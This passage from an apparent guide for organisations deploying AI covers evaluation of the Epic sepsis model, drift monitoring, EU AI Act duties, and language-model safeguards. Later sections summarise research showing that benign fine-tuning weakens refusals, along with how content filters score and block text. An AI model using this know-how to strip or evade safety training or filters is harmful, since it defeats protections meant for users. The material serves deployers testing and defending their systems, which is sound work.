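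Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI, a category that also includes checklists, audit procedures and documentation templates. For 82 of them (36.3%), they found some evidence that the tool's creators had checked whether it was usable or effective. (The paper puts the number of unvalidated tools at 151, but its own totals leave 144.) The count understates how much testing there has been because it excludes later studies by outsiders, but it also includes very weak evidence, such as hypothetical case studies.

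Of the 82 validated tools, 78% address the work of developers, 11% address the work of people who use a model's output in their jobs, and about 10% address the people a system affects. Only 27% cover monitoring after a model goes into use. The review's "deployers" category refers to specialists such as auditors and system integrators, so it would not include a clinic manager who buys a model and puts it to work.

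A tool meant for a broad audience may not have been tested with that audience. *Model cards* are short documents that describe what a model is for, how well it performs and where it may fail. Kuehnert and colleagues list them among the few validated tools that serve leaders, everyday users and affected communities, but the validation was two hypothetical case studies. These show how to fill in a card but don't test whether a manager who reads one would choose a better model.

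## Testing a bought-in model and watching it in use

When a deployer buys a finished model, the supplier has already split the data and chosen a learning algorithm, and provides figures for how well the model performs. Those figures come from the supplier's test data, so the deployer still has to check whether the model works on local patients or customers, and whether it keeps working.

### What outside testing found in the Epic sepsis model

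Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. About a third of the people who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. More than half of US hospitals use electronic records from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. Epic developed the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. The model's information sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5.

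Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on past patients at their own hospital and published the results in 2021. The AUC was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. With an alert at any score of 6 or more, a cut-off within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

| Group of hospital stays | Number |
|---|---|
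| All stays | 38,455 |
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model raised an alert | 6,971 |
| Alert, and the patient developed sepsis | 843 |
| Alert, sepsis, and no timely antibiotics from the doctors | 183 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors were already treating most of those who did. Staff would have had to examine about 38 flagged patients to find one whom doctors had not treated in time.

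Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how Epic defined sepsis and dated its onset. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

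The clinic's infection model had a related fault, because it relied on a column for antibiotics that was still empty when the clinic needed the prediction. In the hospital, the antibiotic order is already in the record, so the sepsis model can use it and will often be right, but by then the doctor already suspects sepsis. A later Michigan study measured this effect. *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. These figures are probably AUCs, in which case 53% is barely better than guessing.

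Epic disputed the 2021 study. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had picked a low cut-off, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital has to tune the model before using it. It added that the model would probably have found 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". The choice of cut-off could help explain the false alarms, but not the low AUC, which doesn't depend on any one cut-off. A higher cut-off would also have missed even more cases than the two thirds missed at the low one. Finding those 183 patients would be a real benefit, but whether it justifies nearly 7,000 alerts depends on how much of nurses' and doctors' time the alerts take up.

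Hospitals had little chance of noticing the problem in daily work. An alert looks like a success when the patient turns out to have sepsis, even if they were already on antibiotics, and a missed case produces no alert. According to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the Michigan researchers wrote that little information about the model's performance was public and that nobody had published an independent validation. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Singh became curious about suppliers that disclosed little about their AI tools only after being asked to chair a university committee on machine learning. Most hospitals that bought the model probably had no such committee at the time.

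### The revised model

Epic released a second version in August 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic had started work on it in February 2021, some months before the Michigan study appeared, and adopted the international definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also fine-tune it on their own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. It did better than the original at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, while the original's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The researchers set the cut-off at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed:

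| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share caught if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The cut-offs matter most to a hospital that has no statistician. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a patient with a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but in none of the other three systems, so no supplier could choose a default that suits all four. The score is also not a percentage risk, although it looks like one.

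The excluded patients met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Epic advises ignoring scores at that stage because they vary too much. The advice is sensible, and doctors may recognise many of these patients without help, but a manager who reads "catches 60%" would probably assume the figure covers every patient with sepsis.

Even a correct AUC can give the wrong idea of what staff will experience. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the second version at three hospitals near Boston, which had not fine-tuned it and were running it without showing the scores to staff. The researchers used a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, and measured performance in two ways:

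| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Highest score in the 8 hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay if there was none | Every hour, whether a high score in the last 2 hours preceded sepsis in the next 8 |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The per-patient method is common in medical research, but it overstates the model's performance. It relies on the hours before sepsis began, which nobody on a ward can identify in advance. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave within about five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm. The per-prediction method is closer to what a nurse sees, though its results depend on the choice of two and eight hours.

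Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a patient, for example for eight hours, so that staff get fewer alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC per prediction fell to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms silenced later alerts when sepsis was developing. This is one result from hospitals that had not tuned the model, but it suggests that silencing repeat alerts can remove useful ones. A hospital should test the silencing rule together with the model.

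The model's errors also differed widely by age, which the average did not show. It flagged about a third of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis and missed about two thirds of patients under 34 who had it.

As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations still used the first, despite four years of critical studies and a better replacement. Some of them may have tested the original and found it good enough, since its performance varies from place to place.

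### How many hospitals test on their own patients

A local test takes more patience than mathematics:

1. The hospital runs the model without showing its scores to staff, and stores each score with the time.
2. After the patients have gone home, clinicians establish who had sepsis and when the staff first acted on it.
3. Somebody discards every score from after that moment.
4. For several cut-offs, they count the cases caught in time and the false alarms for each one.
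5. The people who will have to answer the alerts choose a cut-off.

A head nurse could read the resulting table without knowing how the model works. But somebody has to know that the third step is necessary, even though the test results will look better if it is skipped.

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a national survey of US hospitals. The University of Minnesota reports that about 65% used predictive models, and that 61% of those hospitals had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was more common among hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system. Hospitals that buy a model because they can't build one are therefore less likely to check it.

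Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, give newer figures from the same series of surveys. In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive models had tested at least a few of them for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 74% had tested for bias. The shares are lower for hospitals that had tested all or most of their models, which is probably also what Nong and colleagues counted:

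| Hospitals that checked all or most of their models, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals using predictive models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Users of the market-leading records system | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Users of other records systems | 52% | 45% | 49% |

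Few hospitals reported doing no testing. For accuracy, 15% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% for "none". For bias, 21% answered "don't know" and about 5% answered "none". The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models, the results of any test probably have little influence on how staff use them.

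The survey did not ask what a test consisted of, so a single chart from the supplier's consultant might count. A test by the wider health system also counts, although it may reveal little about how the model performs at a particular hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network, which found that the first Epic model's performance depended on the hospital.

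Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure precisely how often a model catches a condition, however carefully they test it. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients in a year, 33 of them develop sepsis, and the model catches 20 of those cases. That is 61%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 77%. Several similar hospitals could pool their results, or a supplier could publish results by type of hospital.

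These figures cover only predictive models. Hospitals have since adopted generative AI much faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was writing up notes from recorded consultations.

### How a drift monitor works

A model that passes a local test can still get worse later. A drift monitor may give a warning, though almost none of the open-source projects that Ben Amor and colleagues scanned contained one. In the clinic that sorts patients' messages, a monitor would work like this:

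1. The software stores a reference sample, such as the ages of everyone who wrote during the months when the manager tested the model.
2. Every week it collects the ages of the people who wrote that week.
3. It calculates how far apart the two samples are.
4. It compares the result with a threshold.
5. If the result is above the threshold, it alerts the manager.

A common measure for the third step is the *population stability index* (PSI). The software divides the values into groups and adds up, over all groups,

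(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

When the clinic takes over the retiring colleague's patients, the share of messages from patients aged 70 or over rises from one sixth to 60%. The older group contributes (0.60 − 0.167) × ln(3.6) = 0.56, and the younger group contributes (0.40 − 0.833) × ln(0.48) = 0.32. By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 is a major change. The total here is 0.87, so the manager gets an alarm.

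The rule of thumb does not adjust for sample size. Suppose the software uses ten age groups of equal size and the clinic gets 50 messages a week. Even if nothing has changed, the PSI will average about 0.2 by chance and exceed 0.25 in roughly one week in four. With 1,000 messages a week, the average would be below 0.02.

A statistical test takes sample size into account but has the opposite weakness. If a hospital chain compares 100,000 patients from this month with 100,000 from last year, a standard test will detect a 0.3-year difference in average age, which is real but almost certainly doesn't matter. A sensible monitor would require both a statistically significant result and a difference large enough to matter, but somebody has to decide how large that is.

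### Too many alarms

Most models have many inputs, and a monitor usually tests each one. If a model has 50 independent inputs and the monitor tests each at the 5% level, then even when nothing has changed it will raise

50 × 0.05 = 2.5

false alarms per check on average. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

At an average of 2.5 false alarms per check, weekly checks produce 130 a year. The second Epic model uses 66 inputs, which would raise the chance of at least one false alarm per check from 92% to 97% if the inputs were independent. In practice many inputs are related, such as blood pressure and heart rate, so false alarms tend to cluster. This doesn't change the average number per check, but more checks have none.

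Dividing the 5% by the number of inputs, as with repeated safety tests, lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 5% per check, or two or three false alarms a year. The monitor then needs about twice as much data to detect a real change of the same size. A tool can make this correction without asking the user. If it doesn't, a manager who investigates ten alarms and finds nothing will probably ignore the next one, much as nurses come to ignore sepsis alerts.

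### Why drift is not the same as worse predictions

Even a correct drift alarm reports only that the data have changed. The clinic's model puts 4% of younger patients' urgent messages in the wrong pile and 16% of older patients', which made 6% overall when the manager tested it. Here are three things that might happen next:

| Change | PSI for age | Share of urgent messages in the wrong pile |
|---|---|---|
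| A new practice nearby attracts most older patients, whose share falls to 2% | 0.33 | 4.2% |
| The clinic takes over the colleague's patients, and the older group's share rises to 60% | 0.87 | 11.2% |
| Older patients start using an app and write shorter messages, and the model now gets 28% of their urgent ones wrong | 0 | 8% |

The monitor raises an alarm in the first case, although the model's performance has improved, and misses the drop in performance in the third. It might detect the shorter messages if it also measured length. But no monitor on the inputs would help if the messages changed in meaning and not in form.

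Measuring errors directly requires true outcomes, which can arrive late. A wound infection, for example, may take weeks to appear. Until then, software can estimate performance from the model's own probabilities. Suppose that this week the model put 400 messages in the "can wait" pile, with an average predicted probability of being urgent of 0.75%, and 100 in the "today" pile, with an average of 47%. If those probabilities are right, about 3 urgent messages are in the wrong pile and 47 in the right one, so the model missed about 3 of 50 urgent messages, or 6%.

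This works well when the mix of patients changes but the model's probabilities stay accurate for each kind of patient. It fails when the probabilities become inaccurate. In the third row of the table, the model might be as confident about the shorter messages as it was about the longer ones, and the software would still report 6%.

In the clinic, somebody reads the "can wait" messages a day or two later anyway. If the screen had a button for "this should have been answered today", the staff could record most of the true outcomes with almost no extra work. The manager could then follow a rule such as investigating whenever the model gets at least 7 of a week's 50 urgent messages wrong. At a true error rate of 6%, this would cause a false alarm about three times in two years. If the rate rose to 11.2%, the chance of an alarm within four weeks would be 79%. The rule is slow to detect a rise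 to 8%, with about a 10% chance of an alarm each week. But its advantage over a PSI of 0.33 is that a manager can understand "7 of 50 urgent messages in the wrong pile" and knows what to do about it.

True outcomes can mislead too, because a model in use changes what people do. If the nurse phones a patient whom the infection model flagged and prevents the infection, the record shows a false alarm. With sepsis, a false alarm can be recorded as correct, because the standard definition counts a patient as a case only if somebody ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures, although sepsis rates at the four systems did not change after they adopted the new model. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts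 for patient care.

### The supplier's instructions and the EU AI Act

A buyer who can't test a model has to rely on the supplier's documents. Epic's information sheet shows that even an accurate figure may be of little use. To see the problem, a hospital would have had to ask how Epic identified sepsis and what moment it treated as the onset. An untrained reader would probably not think of either question, and model cards have the same weakness unless their template requires these details. Deployers might not act on the answers either, since more than 100 organisations kept the first model after researchers had published the answers.

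The EU's AI Act makes written instructions compulsory for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, they must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. They have to include:

- the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the measures used to test it
- known circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks
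- where appropriate, results for particular groups of people and information about the training and test data
- the arrangements for human oversight and the maintenance the system needs

A supplier could comply with much of this by giving an AUC and a billing-code definition of sepsis. Most readers would still overestimate the model, even though both would be correct.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, stop using it and notify the supplier and the authorities. They must also inform workers before using the system at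 the workplace and, in many cases, tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

The article doesn't explicitly require a deployer to measure accuracy on its own patients or customers before relying on a system, and it bases monitoring on the supplier's instructions. A hospital could therefore follow careful but incomplete instructions exactly and never discover that its model had an AUC of 0.63.

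These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

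The amendment also weakened the rule on staff knowledge. Suppliers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient *AI literacy*, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI with an awareness of its risks. They must now "take measures to support" its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU said that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that the duty still covers organisations of every size, ordinary chatbots, and contractors who use AI on an organisation's behalf. But an afternoon's course might satisfy it, even if staff still could not explain what a false negative is. The stricter requirement for competent and trained overseers remains, but applies only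 to high-risk systems.

One change in the amendment lets deployers use sensitive data to test for bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. A deployer needs such data to compare error rates by ethnicity, for example, but European privacy law normally restricts its use. The change does not require deployers to make such comparisons.

A deployer can also become a supplier under the Act without noticing. Under Article 25, an organisation that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, takes on the supplier's duties, including the technical documentation. The original supplier must then provide information about known limitations and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. If a personnel manager missed that restriction in the terms of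 use and used the chatbot to rank applicants, the organisation would have to meet these duties without any right to the original supplier's help.

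## Language models adapted by the organisations that deploy them

A general chatbot comes with protections against misuse and bad answers, but an organisation that builds its own tool on the same model may get only some of them. The protections depend on how the organisation gets access to the model. Its staff can use the supplier's *consumer app*, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai. A programmer can connect the organisation's own software to the model through a *developer interface* (API). The organisation can also download a published model and run it on its own computers.

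### What a deployer inherits

In *safety training*, suppliers train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, often using human feedback. The effects are built into every copy of the model. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that software places before each conversation, for example to stay politically neutral. A *filter* is a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs or outputs. *Usage limits* are the supplier's rules about what customers may do with the model, such as a ban on deceptive political campaigns. Suppliers enforce these rules by monitoring use and cutting off customers who break them.

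| Protection | Consumer app | Developer interface | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | On | On, but fine-tuning can weaken it | On, but fine-tuning can weaken it |
| System prompt | The supplier's | The deployer has to write one | The deployer has to write one |
| Filters | The supplier's | Some always on, others depend on the supplier | None unless the deployer adds one |
| Usage limits | Rules and monitoring | Rules and monitoring | Licence terms at most, without monitoring |
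| Web search | Often on | The deployer has to switch it on | The deployer has to connect it |

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and updates to that prompt don't apply to the developer interface. An earlier version of the page gave the current date as an example of what the prompt supplies. A programmer who doesn't know this may build an assistant that can't reliably tell whether a deadline has passed.

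A manager is likely to try an idea in the consumer app and then pay someone to build it on the developer interface. The finished tool then runs with different protections from the app's. The manager can write a new system prompt in ordinary language, but participants in Wang and colleagues' study found it hard to put everything they wanted into words.

### A test of voting information

This difference was central to a dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. Gardner (2026) explains in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers entered common questions from Google's search suggestions word for word. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Some errors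 were minor, but 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The share of wrong or outdated answers was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

After a nonprofit tested Claude partly through the developer interface, Anthropic replied that some of the model's safeguards may have been inactive there, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the web. Meta had made a similar argument in 2024, objecting that testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers. A spokesperson told Proof News that Meta's consumer app had responded to the same questions by directing users to authoritative information (*Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information*).

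This is a reasonable defence of the consumer app, if the app does better. It doesn't apply to an assistant that a county office builds through the developer interface, because that assistant would also lack those safeguards. If Claude's web results were comparable, the missing safeguards can't have been the main cause of the errors.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published that April, helps to explain how an app can have many safeguards and still get a deadline wrong. It gives these results for two models of the time:

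| What Anthropic measured | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handed treatment of political views | 95% | 96% |
| Suitable responses to 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests | 100% | 99.8% |
| Suitable responses to simulated influence operations | 94% | 90% |
| Web searches when asked about the midterms | 92% | 95% |

None of these tests measured whether an answer about voting was correct. A model that searches the web can find an old page and repeat last year's deadline. Safety training, filters and usage rules are mainly aimed at people who want something harmful, but these voters were asking an honest question.

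Two other safeguards address the error more directly. On Claude.ai, a banner directs people who ask about voting to TurboVote, a service of the nonprofit Democracy Works. Voters who follow the link can get current information even if Claude's answer is wrong, a benefit that a score based only on the answer would not measure. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in October that it would add Democracy Works' official voting data to Claude. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that the same data were live in ChatGPT by 20 October. Both companies announced these as additions to their own chatbots, so a deployer shouldn't assume that the developer interface includes them. A county office could connect its assistant to its own list of polling places and deadlines,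 which would probably prevent more of these errors than any filter.

Error rates also depend on what researchers count. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. In another study, described by CyberScoop, follow-up tests in three states found that two models' error rates had dropped to zero. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, and fewer than 40% of answers linked to a state election website.

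A deployer can test the finished assistant without settling which study is right. For example, an office clerk can write 20 questions whose answers the office already knows and ask the assistant each one. An assistant that gets one answer in three wrong has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of answering all 20 correctly. One that gets one in ten wrong would still pass 12% of the time, so a longer list is better.

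### Why harmless training data can weaken refusals

Many organisations want a model that writes in their own style or knows their own procedures. One way to get this is to *fine-tune* an existing model, which means training it further on the organisation's own examples. The clinic might use 2,000 questions from patients, with the replies that staff sent.

Fine-tuning changes the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, to make the replies in the examples more likely. It does so by minimising

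the sum, over all examples, of −ln(probability the model gives to the example's reply).

If the probability of a reply rises from 10% to 50%, that example's contribution falls from 2.30 to 0.69. The clinic's examples contain polite, helpful replies and probably no refusals of dangerous requests. The formula therefore doesn't penalise the model for ceasing to refuse such requests, much as ordinary regression didn't penalise the gap between the two groups of job applicants.

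Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then tested them on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. Training on openly harmful examples removed most of the safety training. Training on widely used harmless data also weakened it, but less. The researchers gave the example of developers who build a chatbot for high-school students, trust the original safety training and don't notice that fine-tuning has damaged it.

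Newer models have the same problem. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight downloadable chat models, using only harmless data. They counted refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose by at least 10 percentage points. This happened in 84 of the 138 versions. In the main experiment, which covered seven of the models, the type of data made a large difference:

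| Harmless training data | Versions with weakened refusals | Median rise in harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions with answers, first set | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| General instructions with answers, second set | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Programming instructions with answers | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| Mathematical word problems | 3 of 21 | Mostly a few points at most |
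| Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

Training on the clinic's replies to patients looks more like the first two rows, because patients can ask for anything and the replies nearly always help them. Training a model to sort messages into "today" and "can wait" looks more like the last row. But the type of data is only a rough guide. In the fourth row, all three versions with weakened refusals came from the same model, OLMo-2-13B, with rises of 23 to 35 points.

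Chance also affected how safe the adapted models were. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and data three times, changing only the random seed. The share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled typically differed by 5 percentage points between the three versions, and once by 26. In 4 of 40 combinations, refusals weakened in some versions but not in others. A clinic that retrains its model every few months therefore can't rely on the safety test it ran on the previous version.

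The effect also occurs in models that process sound. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) studied three such models and found that fine-tuning on harmless data raised the share of harmful requests they fulfilled from under 10% to as much as 87%. The researchers had selected the data for that experiment, so the figure is closer to a worst case than to what a typical deployer would see.

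### What changes inside the model

A model might refuse less often after fine-tuning because its internal state no longer differs between harmful and harmless requests, or because that difference remains but no longer leads to a refusal. To find out which, Cao and colleagues built *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal numbers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They built the probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

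At the last word of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions, even one that fulfilled 92% of harmful requests. Slightly later, when the model was about to start its answer, the typical distance between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to 38% of the original in versions whose refusals had weakened, but only to 87% in the others.

This fits one of the explanations that *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises, that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. If so, a repair would have to restore the link between a harmful request and a refusal, but not reteach the model which requests are harmful. The evidence for this is a strong correlation. A probe can show what information is present at some point in the model, but not whether the model uses it.

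### Defences against weakened refusals

A supplier that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen the examples that customers upload for harmful content. This should stop somebody who uploads openly harmful material, but it does not protect the clinic, whose examples contain none. The supplier could instead score each example by how much it is likely to weaken the model's safety, which is the idea behind *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. If the supplier then removed the high-scoring examples, the clinic would lose some of its training data for reasons it could hardly check.

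Repairing a model after damaging fine-tuning is also unreliable. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model for images and text that, after such fine-tuning, invented a description unrelated to the picture. The description scored 95 for harmful or otherwise unwanted behaviour. Further training on harmless data lowered the score to 55, but the new answer was judgmental and relied on stereotypes. Although this is only one answer, the researchers concluded more generally that such training recovers part of the lost safety.

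The supplier can also test the finished model before letting the customer use it. It is uncertain how much this would catch. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned downloadable models themselves, so their results show how large the problem is without a supplier's checks. A guarantee from a method such as HC-RLHF would no longer hold after fine-tuning, because its safety test covers only the model that was tested.

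Deployers can run a simple version of the test themselves. The clinic's manager could write 50 requests that an assistant for patients should refuse, such as help with forging a prescription, and give them to the model before and after fine-tuning. A model that fulfils 1% of such requests will fulfil none or one of the 50 about nine times in ten. If fine-tuning raised that rate by 22 percentage points, the model would fulfil 11 or 12. The manager could notice that difference without statistical training, and is better placed than the supplier to know what a patient might ask. But the manager needs a reason to run the test, because the fine-tuned model's ordinary replies will look better than before.

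The manager also wants the model to do more than refuse. If the clinic needs it to quote current opening hours, staff can put them in the system prompt or let the software look them up. Neither method changes the model's weights, so its safety training is also unchanged, and staff can correct the hours in a minute.

### How a filter decides what to block

Fine-tuning a model doesn't change a filter that runs beside it. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters as a barrier that doesn't directly influence how the model behaves, so they can still block a harmful answer after fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals.

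In Google's developer interface for its Gemini models, described in Google's *Safety settings*, a filter works like this:

1. It checks the text against five *categories*: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and attempts to get around the filters.
2. For each category it produces a *score*, which is a negligible, low, medium or high probability that the text is unsafe.
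3. It compares the score with a *threshold*. "Block few" blocks only a high probability, "Block some" also blocks a medium one, and "Block most" blocks a low one too.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, it takes an *action*. Here the request fails with an error code, and the deployer's software doesn't receive the blocked text.

None of the five categories covers factual errors, such as a wrong voting deadline or medicine dose, so a deployer who switches on every filter still has no protection against false answers stated politely and confidently.

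Blocking a message can itself cause harm. Microsoft's filters include a category for self-harm. Suppose the clinic uses a model to sort patients' messages by urgency, and a patient writes about suicidal thoughts. If the filter blocks that message, the model never sorts it, and software that treats the error as "no result" might leave an urgent message unread. The programmer can prevent this by sending every blocked message straight to a nurse, but must know to expect such errors.

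The score can also be misleading. Google's developer interface scores how *probable* it is that a text is unsafe, not how serious the harm would be, so in Google's example "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up". On Google Cloud, the company's service for larger customers, the default method combines probability with severity, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. Microsoft sets its thresholds by severity. A manager who compares "medium" at two suppliers may therefore be comparing different things.

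### Why most blocked messages can be harmless

A filter with low error rates can still be wrong about most of what it blocks. Take 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

100 × 90% = 90 harmful messages blocked

99,900 × 1% = 999 harmless messages blocked

Only 90 of the 1,089 blocked messages, or 8%, are harmful, and another ten harmful messages get through. The share is low because harmless messages are far more common than harmful ones, not because the filter is badly made. Even the 1% of harmless messages that it blocks outnumber the harmful ones it catches. The same effect made the accuracy of the clinic's infection model misleading.

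Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error. If the filter above is set to "Block some", the two other settings might work out as follows, with invented error rates:

| Setting | Harmful messages blocked (of 100) | Harmless messages blocked (of 99,900) | Share of blocked messages that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block few | 60 | 100 | 38% |
| Block some | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Block most | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

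Going from "Block few" to "Block some" blocks about 30 extra harmless messages for each extra harmful one. The next step blocks about 500 for each. Whether either step is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm is. A children's tutoring service might readily accept the first step, while a support line for victims of violence might not, because its callers have to describe violence to get help.

Most deployers have much less traffic. At the same rates, a clinic with 1,000 messages a month would get one harmful message and about ten wrongly blocked ones. Its staff would mostly hear about the filter from patients complaining that their messages had failed. It would be better to have a person check blocked messages. At a minute each, this would take the clinic about 11 minutes a month, or about 18 hours for the 1,089 messages blocked in every 100,000.

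### Error rates in a deployer's own language and field

A deployer needs the filter's error rates to choose a setting. On its page, Google gives no error rates for any of the thresholds and advises developers to test carefully. Rates measured elsewhere might not apply to patients, who write about blood, genitals and overdoses for good reasons. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary conversations could block far more of theirs.

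Error rates can also differ by language, and an overall average would hide this, as it did for the clinic's older patients. The voting test provides some evidence of this. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish answers to questions about voting in Arizona, Nevada and Texas were refusals, errors or blanks, against 14% of English answers to the same questions. The cause makes little difference to a Spanish-speaking voter, but the figures don't measure how well any one filter works, because they also include the models' own refusals and technical faults.

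The clinic could estimate how often the filter wrongly blocks messages by running old ones through it. If the filter blocks none of 300 randomly chosen harmless messages, the manager can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. To compare languages, the clinic would need 300 harmless messages in each language.

### What happens if the deployer changes nothing

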